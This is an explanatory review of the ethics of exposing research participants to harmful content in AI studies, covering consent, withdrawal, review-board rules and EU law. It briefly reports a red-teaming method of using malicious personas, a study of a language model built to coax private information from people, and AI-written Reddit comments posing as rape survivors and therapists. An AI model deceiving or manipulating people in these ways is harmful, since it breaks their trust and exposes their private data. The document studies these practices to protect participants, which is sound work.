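# Exposing Research Participants to Harmful Online Content in AI Studies: Consent, Withdrawal and Ethics Review

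## What these studies show people, and the principles they answer to

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) often exposes people to harmful content, meaning text, images, audio or video likely to distress, offend or mislead people, whether a person or an AI system made it. A program that detects hate speech is trained on comments that people have read and labelled, and a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will produce threats needs someone to try to make it do so. Many of the people who read this content are crowdworkers, who take on paid tasks one at a time through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. At universities, an institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, reviews studies on people before they start.

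### Four kinds of study

Annotation means labelling examples to train or test an AI system. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired six German speakers through Prolific to label 5,000 comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. The workers marked whether each comment referred to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. All six labelled the first 250 comments, three labelled each of the next 950, and one labelled each of the remaining 3,800. If they split the work evenly, each read about 1,350 comments in four hours and twenty minutes of paid time. The researchers also aimed for two fifths of the sample to be comments that a language model had flagged as hostile, because a classifier needs enough hostile examples to learn from. An annotator therefore sees a much higher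 proportion of such comments than someone scrolling through TikTok.

Some projects are much larger. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators worked in groups of three, one group for each pairing of language and country, and all three members read every tweet assigned to their group. They also labeled 300,000 of the tweets for sensitive categories other than hate. For that part alone, each person read an average of 25,000 tweets, though many tweets in a random sample are harmless.

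In red teaming, people try to make an AI system produce harmful output in order to find its faults. Participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) chose a chatbot and tried one strategy after another to draw out stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. The participants belonged to the stereotyped group themselves. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a tester may take on a persona such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might follow, and then judge how harmful the system's output is. Unlike annotators, who read what others wrote, red-teamers help create the content. Company staff, contractors and volunteers all do this work. More than 2,000 volunteers took part at the DEFCON hacking conference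 in 2023, where the organisers lowered the technical barriers enough for children to join.

Other researchers run experiments on how people react to material that an AI system has written or selected, where the harm may be manipulation more than offence. *Power of Words* (2025) tested, with 84 adults, a language model set up to coax private information out of people, and measured how well it worked and how far it escaped notice. In 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users that they were being studied, and some of the accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) discusses that case and proposes the name "social challenge study" for research that deliberately introduces a risk to individuals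 or communities in order to learn from it. The name comes from medical challenge trials, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers on purpose.

The last kind of study tests tools for moderation, which means deciding which posts a site removes. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rewords the insult. Eighty people acted as moderators for a fictional Korean news site. Each read 100 real comments, half of them hateful, rated how severe the hate was from 1 to 5, and chose to delete or keep each comment. Twenty of the 80 saw the comments in their original wording, because measuring a protective tool's effect requires an unprotected comparison group. Related tools help people respond to online abuse or cope with it. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), ten people wrote replies to offensive posts with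 and without AI help, and *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) covers a tool that alters upsetting content to suit each viewer's sensitivities.

### Kinds of harm

The mildest harm is temporary distress. To measure it, Park and colleagues asked participants just before and just after the task how strongly they felt six pleasant and six unpleasant emotions, then subtracted one total from the other. This score measures mood at the end of the session but does not measure how participants felt over the following week.

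Lasting symptoms include intrusive memories, nightmares, poor sleep and a constant state of alarm. Around 2000, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which compiles language data for research, was already arranging stress-relieving activities after people annotating broadcast news reported nightmares about the task (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond Fair Pay*). Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teamers who play a malicious character can also suffer moral injury, meaning guilt and shame at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs.

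Red-teaming may be stressful even when the red-teamer knows that the other party is a machine and that nobody gets hurt. Pendse and colleagues support this with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed bodily signs of stress although they knew the learner was not real, and they showed weaker signs even when the learner communicated only by text. This is good evidence of stress during the session. The claim of lasting injury rests on red-teamers' own reports and on analogies with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers. It also concerns people who do such work as a job, so it may not hold for someone who spends an hour in an experiment.

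Exposure can also change what people believe without feeling unpleasant. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott Clifford and Brian Sullivan, who put 18 questions about conspiracy theories into a survey and followed the same respondents over several weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3 per cent after exposure. Someone whose opinions shift may never notice, and so has no reason to complain or leave the study. A similar worry about hate speech is that it could harden prejudice. Participants interviewed by Park and colleagues raised this themselves, saying that a long run of hateful comments can make biased opinions seem normal.

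Hateful content is harder on readers who belong to the group it attacks, but researchers often want those readers because they may recognise insults that others miss. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) goes furthest in drawing on their experience. Before labelling potentially hateful posts, annotators talked about their own marginalisation, and several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The paper calls this burden deliberate and advises others who use the method to account for the emotional labour it requires of workers. The researchers behind *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, were more cautious. They looked for annotators who knew the country and the language but did not require them to disclose any experience of gender-based harm.

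Managers can also change who is exposed to harmful content. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, one interviewee described a company that gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women after a manager remarked that the work could harm the men's health.

### The Belmont principles and the safeguards they support

Review boards exist because researchers have abused the people they studied. The best-known American case is the Tuskegee syphilis study. Shmueli and colleagues recount that researchers observed 399 poor Black men with latent syphilis between 1932 and 1972. The researchers had recruited the men with a false promise of free healthcare, and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. In 1974, the US National Research Act set up a commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. The commission's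 1979 Belmont Report became the basis of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the report's full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

An IRB applies these principles to individual studies. Before the researchers recruit anyone, the board checks that they have reduced the risks as far as they can, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that prospective participants can understand the consent form. Sen and colleagues note that such boards are much more common in North America than elsewhere. The ten participants in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* could withdraw freely and had someone to contact if they became distressed, but no board had formally reviewed the study.

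Respect for persons, the first Belmont principle, requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. Informed consent, which follows from this principle, is a voluntary agreement to take part, given after learning what the study involves and what its risks are. Researchers who use harmful content usually provide that information in two forms. A content warning describes the material before participants see it, and a risk statement in the consent form describes the harm or discomfort that may result. The consent form for *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), whose Mechanical Turk workers labelled stereotypes in Reddit posts, included both in two sentences under the heading "Potential risks and discomfort".

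Respect for persons also supports the right to withdraw from a study at any time without penalty, since consent would mean little if people had to stay. Participants in *Power of Words* could quit, have their data deleted and still be paid. An opt-out is a narrower right that lets someone decline particular material or tasks and continue with the rest. Participants in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, for example, had the right to skip segments without consequence.

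Full disclosure sometimes defeats the purpose of a study. For example, people who know that a chatbot is designed to draw out secrets will guard them. Under the Belmont Report, researchers may withhold information only if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan a debriefing where appropriate. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as no greater than that of daily life or routine tests. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants afterwards what the study was about, correct any false information they showed them, and point them to support.

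Beneficence is the duty to do no harm and to weigh any remaining harm against the benefits. The commission wanted someone to determine whether a study needs human subjects at all, which is now a practical question for annotation because language models can also label comments. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments and $28 for a language model's labels on nearly 26,000. Classifiers trained on the larger machine-labelled set did better than those trained on human labels for three of the four base models they tried. They say one motive for the work was to spare people from hostile content. They still needed human labels as the standard for scoring every classifier, so their approach reduces people's exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

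When people must see harmful material, beneficence supports breaks, limits on how much each person sees, and access to help. *Activating the Annotator* capped the number of turns in its conversations about marginalisation, and nobody pressed annotators who gave answers with little detail on sensitive subjects. The red-teamers in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* had a meditation break after the task. At the end, the researchers told them that discomfort was a natural response and gave them details of free counselling. Gillespie and colleagues add two measures, monitoring people's mood and letting them choose topics they can tolerate.

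Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It requires fair selection, which means researchers should not pick people merely because they are easy to reach or pressure. Crowdwork makes this rule harder to follow. Shmueli and colleagues point out that many Mechanical Turk workers live in poorer countries such as India and Bangladesh, and these workers may be unable to turn down unpleasant work. The commission also held that groups already under strain should not be the first to take on new risks, unless the research bears directly on their situation. Red teaming by people whom a stereotype targets relies on that exception.

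### Worker, participant or both

All these safeguards apply to research participants, but the people reading the content are not always participants. The moderators in Park and colleagues' experiment and the annotators whom Hakimi and colleagues hired all read hostile comments and judged each one. Park and colleagues were studying the moderators themselves, whereas Hakimi and colleagues mainly wanted the annotators' labels.

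Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that someone who only supplies labels is best seen as an extension of the research team. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so the same task should not count as an experiment on a crowdworker who does it. Under the law, whether the worker is a human subject depends on whether the information is about the worker or merely comes from the worker. Kaushik and colleagues still want these workers to be protected, but through the rules on employment and workplace safety.

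The choice matters because the two sets of rules protect people differently. Research participants can expect a consent form and the freedom to withdraw, and often an independent committee has reviewed the study beforehand. For employees, Pendse and colleagues stress that the employer has the duty to identify hazards and guard against them. But Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and outsourced workers have even weaker protection. Crowdworkers can lack both kinds of protection if a review board regards the task as ordinary labour and the platform offers none of the protections of a regular job. Most of the firms described in *Organization Matters* did not offer formal psychological help even to their own red-teamers.

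Some projects treat the same people as both workers and participants. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a staffing agency helped recruit four temporary workers to annotate potentially toxic texts for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, at $15 an hour. The researchers obtained IRB approval, and each worker signed a consent form before starting. Each worker stood to earn about $2,400, and an hourly worker who leaves early loses the remaining wages.

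## How a review board judges such a study

A review board in the United States follows the Common Rule, whose current text is published in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations as eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The rule binds institutions that take federal research money or have agreed to follow it, and Shmueli and colleagues report that virtually all American universities apply it to every study on people, whoever pays. The board asks whether the project is research, whether it has human subjects and whether it is exempt. If it needs a full assessment, the board estimates the risk and checks the plan against a list of conditions for approval.

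Suppose a university team wants to train a hate speech classifier. It hires 500 workers on Mechanical Turk, and each spends about an hour rating 100 hateful posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Every post gets five ratings, so the team collects 50,000 ratings of 10,000 posts.

### Research and human subjects

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The 500-worker project qualifies if the team hopes to learn something that holds beyond its own 10,000 posts. The definition doesn't require publication, although some computer scientists think it does. Shmueli and colleagues found course material from Carnegie Mellon University that advised students to consider approval in case they later wanted to discuss results in a paper. Coursework is an exception, but students may later want to reuse the data for research. The University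 of Michigan lets them apply for permission afterwards, whereas Winthrop University never approves a project retroactively, so its students may have to collect the data again.

A human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher either obtains it by intervening or interacting with the person and then uses or analyses it, or handles private information that identifies the person. Interaction includes any communication, so posting a task online and collecting the answers counts. Whether crowdworkers are human subjects therefore depends almost entirely on whether the information is about them.

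In some studies, crowdworkers are clearly human subjects because the researchers analyze the workers' own behavior. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment that compared how two groups of workers behaved when one wrote questions about a passage and the other wrote questions meant to fool a language model. Another study had each worker write seven truths and seven plausible lies, then examined how deception varied with age and gender.

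Kaushik and colleagues think labelling is different. They compare crowdworkers with researchers who label their own data, but this comparison alone does not settle the matter, because both could be human subjects. They therefore add that labels are used to build an instrument, such as a classifier, and are not the evidence that the study analyses. They also argue that the opposite view has an absurd consequence. If getting information from a person were enough to make that person a subject, every member of every research team would be one, because scientists get information from their colleagues all day.

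Universities disagree about whether asking people about things, rather than about themselves, counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University counts any study that collects data through interviews, surveys or observation and makes the data public, regardless of whom the data are about. The University of Washington, which Shmueli and colleagues cite, holds that asking what people think about something usually produces information about them.

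Hate speech ratings are a hard case because they are partly opinions. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that such labels can indicate a worker's politics, and *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. In that study, 2,622 Germans and Americans rated the hatefulness of invented posts on a 100-point scale. People on the left gave scores 6 points higher on average than people on the right, and women gave scores 3 points higher than men. Differences of that size reveal little about any one person. A team that averages five ratings per post and never looks at who gave them also makes no use of what the ratings reveal about the raters, and the Common Rule requires such use or analysis for a rater to count as a human subject.

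The team could still involve human subjects by accident, because worker IDs can identify people. Mechanical Turk gives researchers a fixed 14-character ID for each worker, which Amazon links to the worker's name, email address and bank account. Searching for an ID on Google can also lead to product reviews that the worker wrote under it. Shmueli and colleagues count the ID as identifiable private information and recommend replacing it with a pseudonym that nobody can trace back.

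None of these tests concerns harm. A worker reads the same 100 posts whether the team studies the posts or the worker, but only studying the worker clearly requires the board's review. Kaushik and colleagues show how researchers can avoid review as a result, even unintentionally. One group hires workers to write text for a dataset and releases it with anonymous worker numbers. Another group later trains a model on the dataset to predict which worker wrote what. Possibly neither group needs approval, because the first did not analyse the workers and the second never interacted with them, although a single group doing both would have needed it. In their example with toxic content, crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. The project's researchers also sorted the workers' own messages by type of offensive language, so someone could later use the data to infer which workers were good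 at being abusive or inclined to it.

Kaushik and colleagues would close part of this gap by adding the word "releases" to the regulation, so that anyone who collects data through interaction and plans to share it would need approval. They also want boards to consider related studies together, because a team that keeps its data private could otherwise still avoid approval by splitting its project into two applications. Joint review would be awkward in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

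On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the 500-worker project as first described has no human subjects, provided the team discards the IDs. Loyola's board would probably consider all 500 workers human subjects. If the team also asks workers about their political views and compares the ratings of left and right, the workers are human subjects on any reading, and the board then considers whether the study qualifies for an exemption.

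### Why hateful posts fit the exemptions badly

Exempt research is research on human subjects that falls into a listed low-risk category and is therefore free from most of the rule's requirements. Researchers cannot grant themselves an exemption. Kaushik and colleagues hold that a board must certify it, while the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, also allows an official named by the institution to do so. Shmueli and colleagues expect most crowdsourced language tasks to qualify. Two of the categories matter for tasks with harmful content, and they differ greatly in how they treat offensive material.

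The survey exemption covers research that involves only surveys, interviews, educational tests or the observation of public behaviour. The study must also meet one of three conditions about disclosure: the researchers record answers in a form that does not readily identify anyone, disclosure could not reasonably harm participants (through prosecution or job loss, for instance), or the board carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements. The exemption has no condition about how upsetting the questions may be, so an anonymous questionnaire that quotes hateful posts could formally qualify.

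The exemption is difficult to apply because it covers research that includes only interactions, and the Common Rule treats a manipulation of the subject or the subject's surroundings as an intervention. One board might regard the 500-worker task as a survey that includes long quotations, while another might say that the team is exposing people to hateful material to see how they respond. The task would be hard to call a survey if the team showed hateful posts to half the workers and harmless posts to the rest to compare their moods afterwards.

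An intervention needs the other exemption, for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. It must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect. The researcher must also have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions and dividing a small sum of money.

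The 500-worker project can hardly meet the condition on offence, because the team picked the posts for being hateful. A content warning in the consent form would document that the team has reason to expect offence, but leaving it out would not help, since the team would still know what the posts contain. Because the intervention consists of showing workers the posts, it is a weak defence to say that they may be disgusted by a post without being offended at the request to rate it.

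Age is another obstacle to exemption. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults, and the survey exemption does not cover surveys of children, yet Shmueli and colleagues note that it is hard to be sure everyone on Mechanical Turk is an adult. CITI Program, which trains researchers and board members, tells investigators that boards may ask them to confirm participants' ages and describe any identifiers before exempting an internet study. It lists online risks that boards try to protect people against, including damage to reputation, loss of control over one's data and the permanence of published findings. These risks apply to the people who wrote the posts, so a board that relied on the list alone could miss the different risk to a worker who has to read 100 of them.

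### Minimal risk and "daily life"

The level of risk decides how much scrutiny a study gets if it is not exempt. If the risk is no more than minimal and the study fits a category on a list from the Department of Health and Human Services, the chair or one experienced member can review it. That reviewer can approve the study or require changes but cannot reject it. Studies on the list are presumed to carry no more than minimal risk, so a reviewer who disagrees must record the reasons. Riskier studies go to a meeting where a majority of the board's members must be present, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific. The board then reviews the project at least once a year.

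The standard compares both the likelihood and the severity of the expected harm or discomfort with those of daily life or routine tests. By this standard, showing participants hate speech seems easy to justify, because many people come across hateful posts online on an ordinary day and a study that shows them more of the same would add nothing unusual.

But the definition compares amounts of harm, and the fact that people often see hateful posts does not establish how much distress the posts cause or that a study would cause the same amount. The quantity of posts also differs. For someone whose feed normally contains two hateful posts a day, 100 posts in an hour is fifty days' worth. People at home can scroll past a post, mute the sender or put the phone away, but a rater has to read each post closely enough to judge it and is paid to do so.

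However, discomfort does not necessarily increase in proportion to the number of posts. Munzert and colleagues found that people rated the second to eighth posts they saw as less hateful than the first. They also point out that their participants were judging the posts rather than being targeted by them, which may make the posts easier to bear. These observations are not fully reassuring, because people may be getting used to the material, which could itself be harmful, and a worker who belongs to the group under attack can be both judge and target.

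The regulation also doesn't specify whose daily life it means. If it means the participant's own, researchers could, under lighter review, show more abuse to people who already suffer it constantly and almost anything to professional content moderators. This is hard to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice, under which researchers should not add to the burdens of people who already carry many. If it means the life of an ordinary member of the public, the same standard applies to everyone, but the board still has to decide whose reaction to compare with it. Shmueli and colleagues stress that harm depends on how sensitive a worker is to the particular content, and they think that labelling such material may exceed minimal risk. It seems most sensible to keep the ordinary person's life as the standard and ask how the most exposed participants are likely to react, because the team will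 recruit some of them.

The probability of harm matters as well as its severity. Suppose 1 in 100 workers would lose sleep over the posts. A team with ten participants would probably see no cases, but a team with 500 should expect five. Each person's risk is the same in both studies, but the larger number makes the outcome harder to dismiss as a fluke and gives the board a reason to ask what the team will do for those five.

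A board could reasonably decide either way whether the 500-worker project exposes participants to more than an adult puts up with in ordinary life. Crude insults, with a button to skip any post, probably don't exceed that level, but a hundred threats to kill people of the worker's own religion probably do. If the sample contains both, the board should judge the study by the threats. Measurements of participants' distress would be better evidence than arguments about what is on the internet.

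### Approval, consent and withdrawal

Whichever route the review takes, the board can approve the study only if it finds that:

- the design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk;
- the remaining risk is reasonable in view of any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of participants is fair;
- the researchers will obtain and document consent, unless the board waives this;
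- where appropriate, they will monitor the data for signs of danger to participants and protect people's privacy;
- people who are open to pressure, including the economically disadvantaged, have additional safeguards.

Because a study must avoid unnecessary risk, a board can ask the 500-worker team why each post needs five ratings. With three, the team would need 30,000 ratings instead of 50,000, and each worker would read 60 posts instead of 100. The team might answer that it needs five to compare raters of different politics, but that justifies the extra ratings only if the comparison is worth showing each worker 40 more hateful posts. The board can also ask the team to monitor withdrawals, so that if many workers leave after a certain batch of posts, someone notices before the remaining workers reach it.

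When weighing risks against benefits, the board may count the value of the knowledge gained but should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying it. It should therefore not refuse approval because a government might use the finished classifier to censor its critics. It should consider whether reading the posts could change the workers' own attitudes, since that would be an effect of taking part.

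The consent form must begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to join. In a study of hate speech, the form should say that participants will see hateful content before it describes data storage. It must explain the study's purpose, length and procedures, any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, any benefits, and how far the researchers will keep records confidential. It must also name someone to contact with questions or after an injury. If the study poses more than minimal risk, the form must say whether injured participants can get compensation or medical treatment. It may not ask participants to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

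Every form must also state that taking part is voluntary and that people may stop at any time "without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are otherwise entitled. The regulation does not settle whether a paid worker who stops after 40 of the 100 posts is entitled to the whole fee, two fifths of it or nothing. A board can make the team state this in the form, because a form should, when appropriate, cover the consequences of withdrawing.

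Florida Atlantic University's *Guidance for Internet-Based Human Subjects Research* requires online surveys to explain at the outset whether participants can retrieve and discard their answers, and it suggests a "no response" option for sensitive questions. The team running the 500-worker study may have to tell participants that they cannot take their answers back, because if it deletes the worker IDs to protect privacy, it can no longer find and remove one worker's ratings.

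A click can replace a signature on paper, since the regulation accepts electronic signatures. The board can drop the signature altogether if the risk is minimal and the study includes nothing that would normally need written consent outside research. Doing without consent itself, or leaving out parts of it, is much harder. Under the general waiver, the board must find that:

- the risk is no more than minimal;
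- the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in any other form;
- the change will not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Suppose the 500-worker team wants to remove the content warning because it might make people rate the posts as more hateful. If the board has found more than minimal risk, the request fails. It also fails if the risk is minimal, because the study is practicable with the warning: the team could give it to all workers and still compare them with one another. Researchers who post material in a live forum without telling its users can more easily argue that their study would be impracticable if they told them, but they must still persuade the board that the risk to those users, who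 have not consented, is minimal.

### How one study handled it

Munzert and colleagues studied what the public thinks should happen to people who post hate speech. In early 2019 they showed eight invented social media posts to each of 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans. The posts attacked women, Muslim immigrants or political camps, and ranged from mild generalisations about a group to statements that its members should be killed. Participants rated how offensive and hateful each post was, then chose penalties from a list that ran from deletion to prison. Review boards at Princeton and the University of Southern California approved the study, and the University of Illinois authorised it under an agreement between institutions.

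The researchers argue that they had to show people realistic cases, because views about hate speech in the abstract don't account for who is speaking and what they say. The two main risks they name are distress, especially among participants from a group under attack, and normalisation, in which repeated exposure might dull people's reactions or strengthen harmful attitudes.

To limit distress, the researchers warned participants just before showing the posts that some might be "unpleasant or repugnant" and told them that they could skip the questions. They also left out extreme material such as graphic depictions of violence. To avoid normalising the content, they introduced the posts as potentially problematic. The paper's ethics section does not mention a debriefing or any source of support afterwards.

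These precautions are reasonable for eight short texts, but they have two weaknesses. The consent statement that the researchers quote describes a short survey and the tracking of people's web use, so participants had already joined when they were warned that they would see hateful messages. The safeguard against normalisation also conflicted with part of the experiment. To test the effect of different introductions, the researchers told a randomly chosen third of participants that hateful messages should not be deleted or prosecuted, in order to protect free expression.

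The study produced some evidence on normalisation, though it did not measure distress. Perceived hatefulness dropped after the first post, which the researchers interpreted as desensitisation, in line with earlier research. Yet participants became more willing to delete posts as they went on, which would be surprising if they were coming to accept them. The first post may have looked worse only because participants had nothing to compare it with.

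A randomised comparison gives firmer evidence. Half the participants answered questions about free speech before seeing the posts and half afterwards. Those who had seen the posts were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be allowed to express deeply offensive opinions in public. Among the Germans, support for an anti-Muslim slogan was about 5 points lower after exposure. In the short run, then, exposure changed participants' political views slightly but did not make them more hostile to Muslims. People would not expect such a change from a warning about unpleasant content. The 500-worker project would show each person more than twelve times as many posts, so a board should not assume that the same precautions would be enough.

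### Company work and the European Union's rules

Much of the work with harmful content never reaches a review board. The Common Rule does not bind a company that takes no federal research money and has not agreed to follow it, even if the company's work is research by any ordinary standard. The work may also fall outside the rule's definition of research because it is not meant to produce generalizable knowledge, as when a company hires 500 contractors to rate posts to improve its own moderation filter. Shmueli and colleagues worry that treating every university crowdworker as a human subject would put academics at a disadvantage against such companies. That concern about competition is fair, but it does not help the contractors, who read the same posts as the university's workers.

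The European Union (EU) AI Act requires companies as well as universities to obtain consent, but only for a narrow kind of testing. Article 60 governs tests of "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up version of the text as amended this summer, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't respond, the test is treated as approved unless national law rules this out. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. The authority can inspect the test without notice and can suspend or end it. Any ethics review that other laws require must still take place.

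Article 61 requires freely given consent before anyone takes part, with a dated record and a copy for the participant. The developer must explain the aims, conditions and expected length of the test, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The Common Rule's consent elements include no right to deletion, but they do require a description of foreseeable risks and discomforts. Article 61 mentions only "possible inconvenience", a mild term for the possible effects of reading a hundred hateful posts. Law enforcement systems can be tested without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people involved and the developer deletes their data afterwards.

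These rules, in Article 60 of the Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act to extend real-world testing to more kinds of product and postpone the main obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A developer who tests a high-risk system on the public today therefore needs participants' consent, although most requirements for the system itself do not apply yet.

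Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act will protect few of the people who read harmful content for AI research. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and rating posts to train a classifier is not a real-world test of a finished system. If a European company ran the 500-worker project, neither article would apply, and the workers would have to rely on data protection law, employment law and whatever the company chose to offer them.

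## Arguments about consent, withdrawal and deliberate exposure

The law does not settle how much harmful material researchers may deliberately show people, or what they owe a participant who wants to stop. Medical ethicists have argued about both questions for decades, partly because of challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers with a disease such as malaria to test a vaccine or learn how the disease develops.

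### The comparison with challenge trials

Sen and colleagues start from the premise that anyone who deliberately creates bad conditions for people in order to learn something must justify the risk, keep it low, obtain consent or justify doing without it, and accept independent oversight. They offer the medical rules as a supplement to the ethics codes of social science, and don't claim that reading lies online is as dangerous as malaria.

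The comparison with challenge trials only partly fits annotation. Doctors in a challenge trial study the infection, whereas a team that only wants labels does not need the posts to affect the workers at all. In that respect, an annotator is more like a laboratory technician who handles the virus than a volunteer who receives it. But the team still chooses to show workers the posts, and Sen and colleagues include labelling among the activities that expose people to misinformation at unknown risk.

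A scientific rationale for the previous section's 500-worker hate speech project requires a well-defined question and a reason to think the answer will help someone. Wanting a better classifier is too vague. The research team could say, for instance, that current classifiers miss a particular kind of coded insult and that the new labels would help catch it.

Doctors must also show that no other method would answer their question. Sen and colleagues admit that researchers who study online behaviour can rarely show this, because they can usually use old data or a simulation. Sen and colleagues instead ask whether the alternative would give equally valid and realistic knowledge at the same scale, and they want researchers to record why they rejected it. This condition could greatly reduce exposure in an annotation project. If 10,000 hateful posts each need five ratings, people read hateful posts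 50,000 times. If a language model labelled the training posts, as in Hakimi and colleagues' study, and people rated only the 2,000 posts used for testing, that number would fall to 10,000.

Challenge trials use the lowest dose that still produces an answer. Sen and colleagues would measure the dose of harmful content by how often, how intensely and for how long people see it. Researchers can count posts and minutes, but there is no unit of intensity, so a board can't calculate how many crude insults equal one death threat.

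A research team needs to know how harm grows with the number of posts each person reads before it can decide how to divide the work. It could have 500 people read 100 posts each or 5,000 people read 10 each. If every post does the same small amount of harm, the total is the same either way. If people are unharmed by the first few dozen posts and only then begin to suffer, the larger group is much safer. But if the first few posts do the most harm, as Munzert and colleagues' ratings faintly suggest, using the larger group exposes ten times as many people to that initial harm.

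Changing how content is presented can sometimes reduce the risk without reducing the amount participants see. In the conspiracy survey that Sen and colleagues cite, belief rose mainly when people had to agree or disagree with a bare statement. The effect mostly disappeared when they could choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation. A team labelling misinformation could therefore show the correct account next to each false claim. This wouldn't work for threats, because they have no correct version to show.

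Challenge trials usually recruit healthy adults aged 18 to 30 and exclude people at higher risk. Sen and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" participant would be online. For misinformation, they suggest screening out people with known risk factors, such as job insecurity, but this could exclude a large share of crowdworkers. The risk that hate speech poses to a reader depends on which group each post attacks, so a single test at the start can't sort workers into fit and unfit. Screening for past trauma would also mean collecting medical histories from people hired for an hour's work.

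Doctors isolate infected volunteers to protect third parties, but a researcher can't stop a participant from repeating a false story to friends, which is the example Sen and colleagues give. In hate speech annotation, the more ordinary danger is that children will see the posts on the screen of someone working at home. The instructions can warn annotators not to work with children in the room.

The comparison with infection trials is weakest when a participant is harmed. Doctors watch their volunteers closely and have antiviral drugs or oxygen ready. A team on Mechanical Turk can't see that a worker is upset and has no agreed treatment to offer. Sen and colleagues suggest fact-checking tools, alerts and psychological support, but none of these works like a drug that clears an infection. The team should therefore limit exposure more strictly, because it can't count on being able to undo the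 harm.

Follow-up is easier to copy. The team could send each worker a short questionnaire after a week and again after a month. It would need to keep the workers' IDs, contrary to the advice to discard them, but the team could store the IDs in a separate file and delete that file after the second questionnaire.

Annotators can withdraw more safely than infected volunteers. In *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) point out that people who leave a challenge trial after infection may endanger themselves and others. An annotator who closes the browser ends the exposure at once and endangers nobody. However, the people who leave early probably include the most distressed, and they never reach the debriefing and helpline number on the final page, so both should be on every page.

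### How far the right to withdraw extends

The right to leave a study was once much narrower. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace it to the Nuremberg Code, which dates from the trials of Nazi doctors. The code let people end an experiment only if they had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. Under that rule, an annotator who was only disgusted might have had to keep reading. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research principles, now lets people withdraw at any time without reprisal.

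Sarah Edwards, a research ethicist at University College London, thinks the right to withdraw has become too broad. In *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005), she argues that an absolute right can defeat its own purpose, because autonomy is more than acting on a whim. She says researchers are so afraid of coercing people that they don't encourage participants who want to finish but face practical difficulties. They also screen out people who seem likely to drop out, and those people lose access to experimental treatments.

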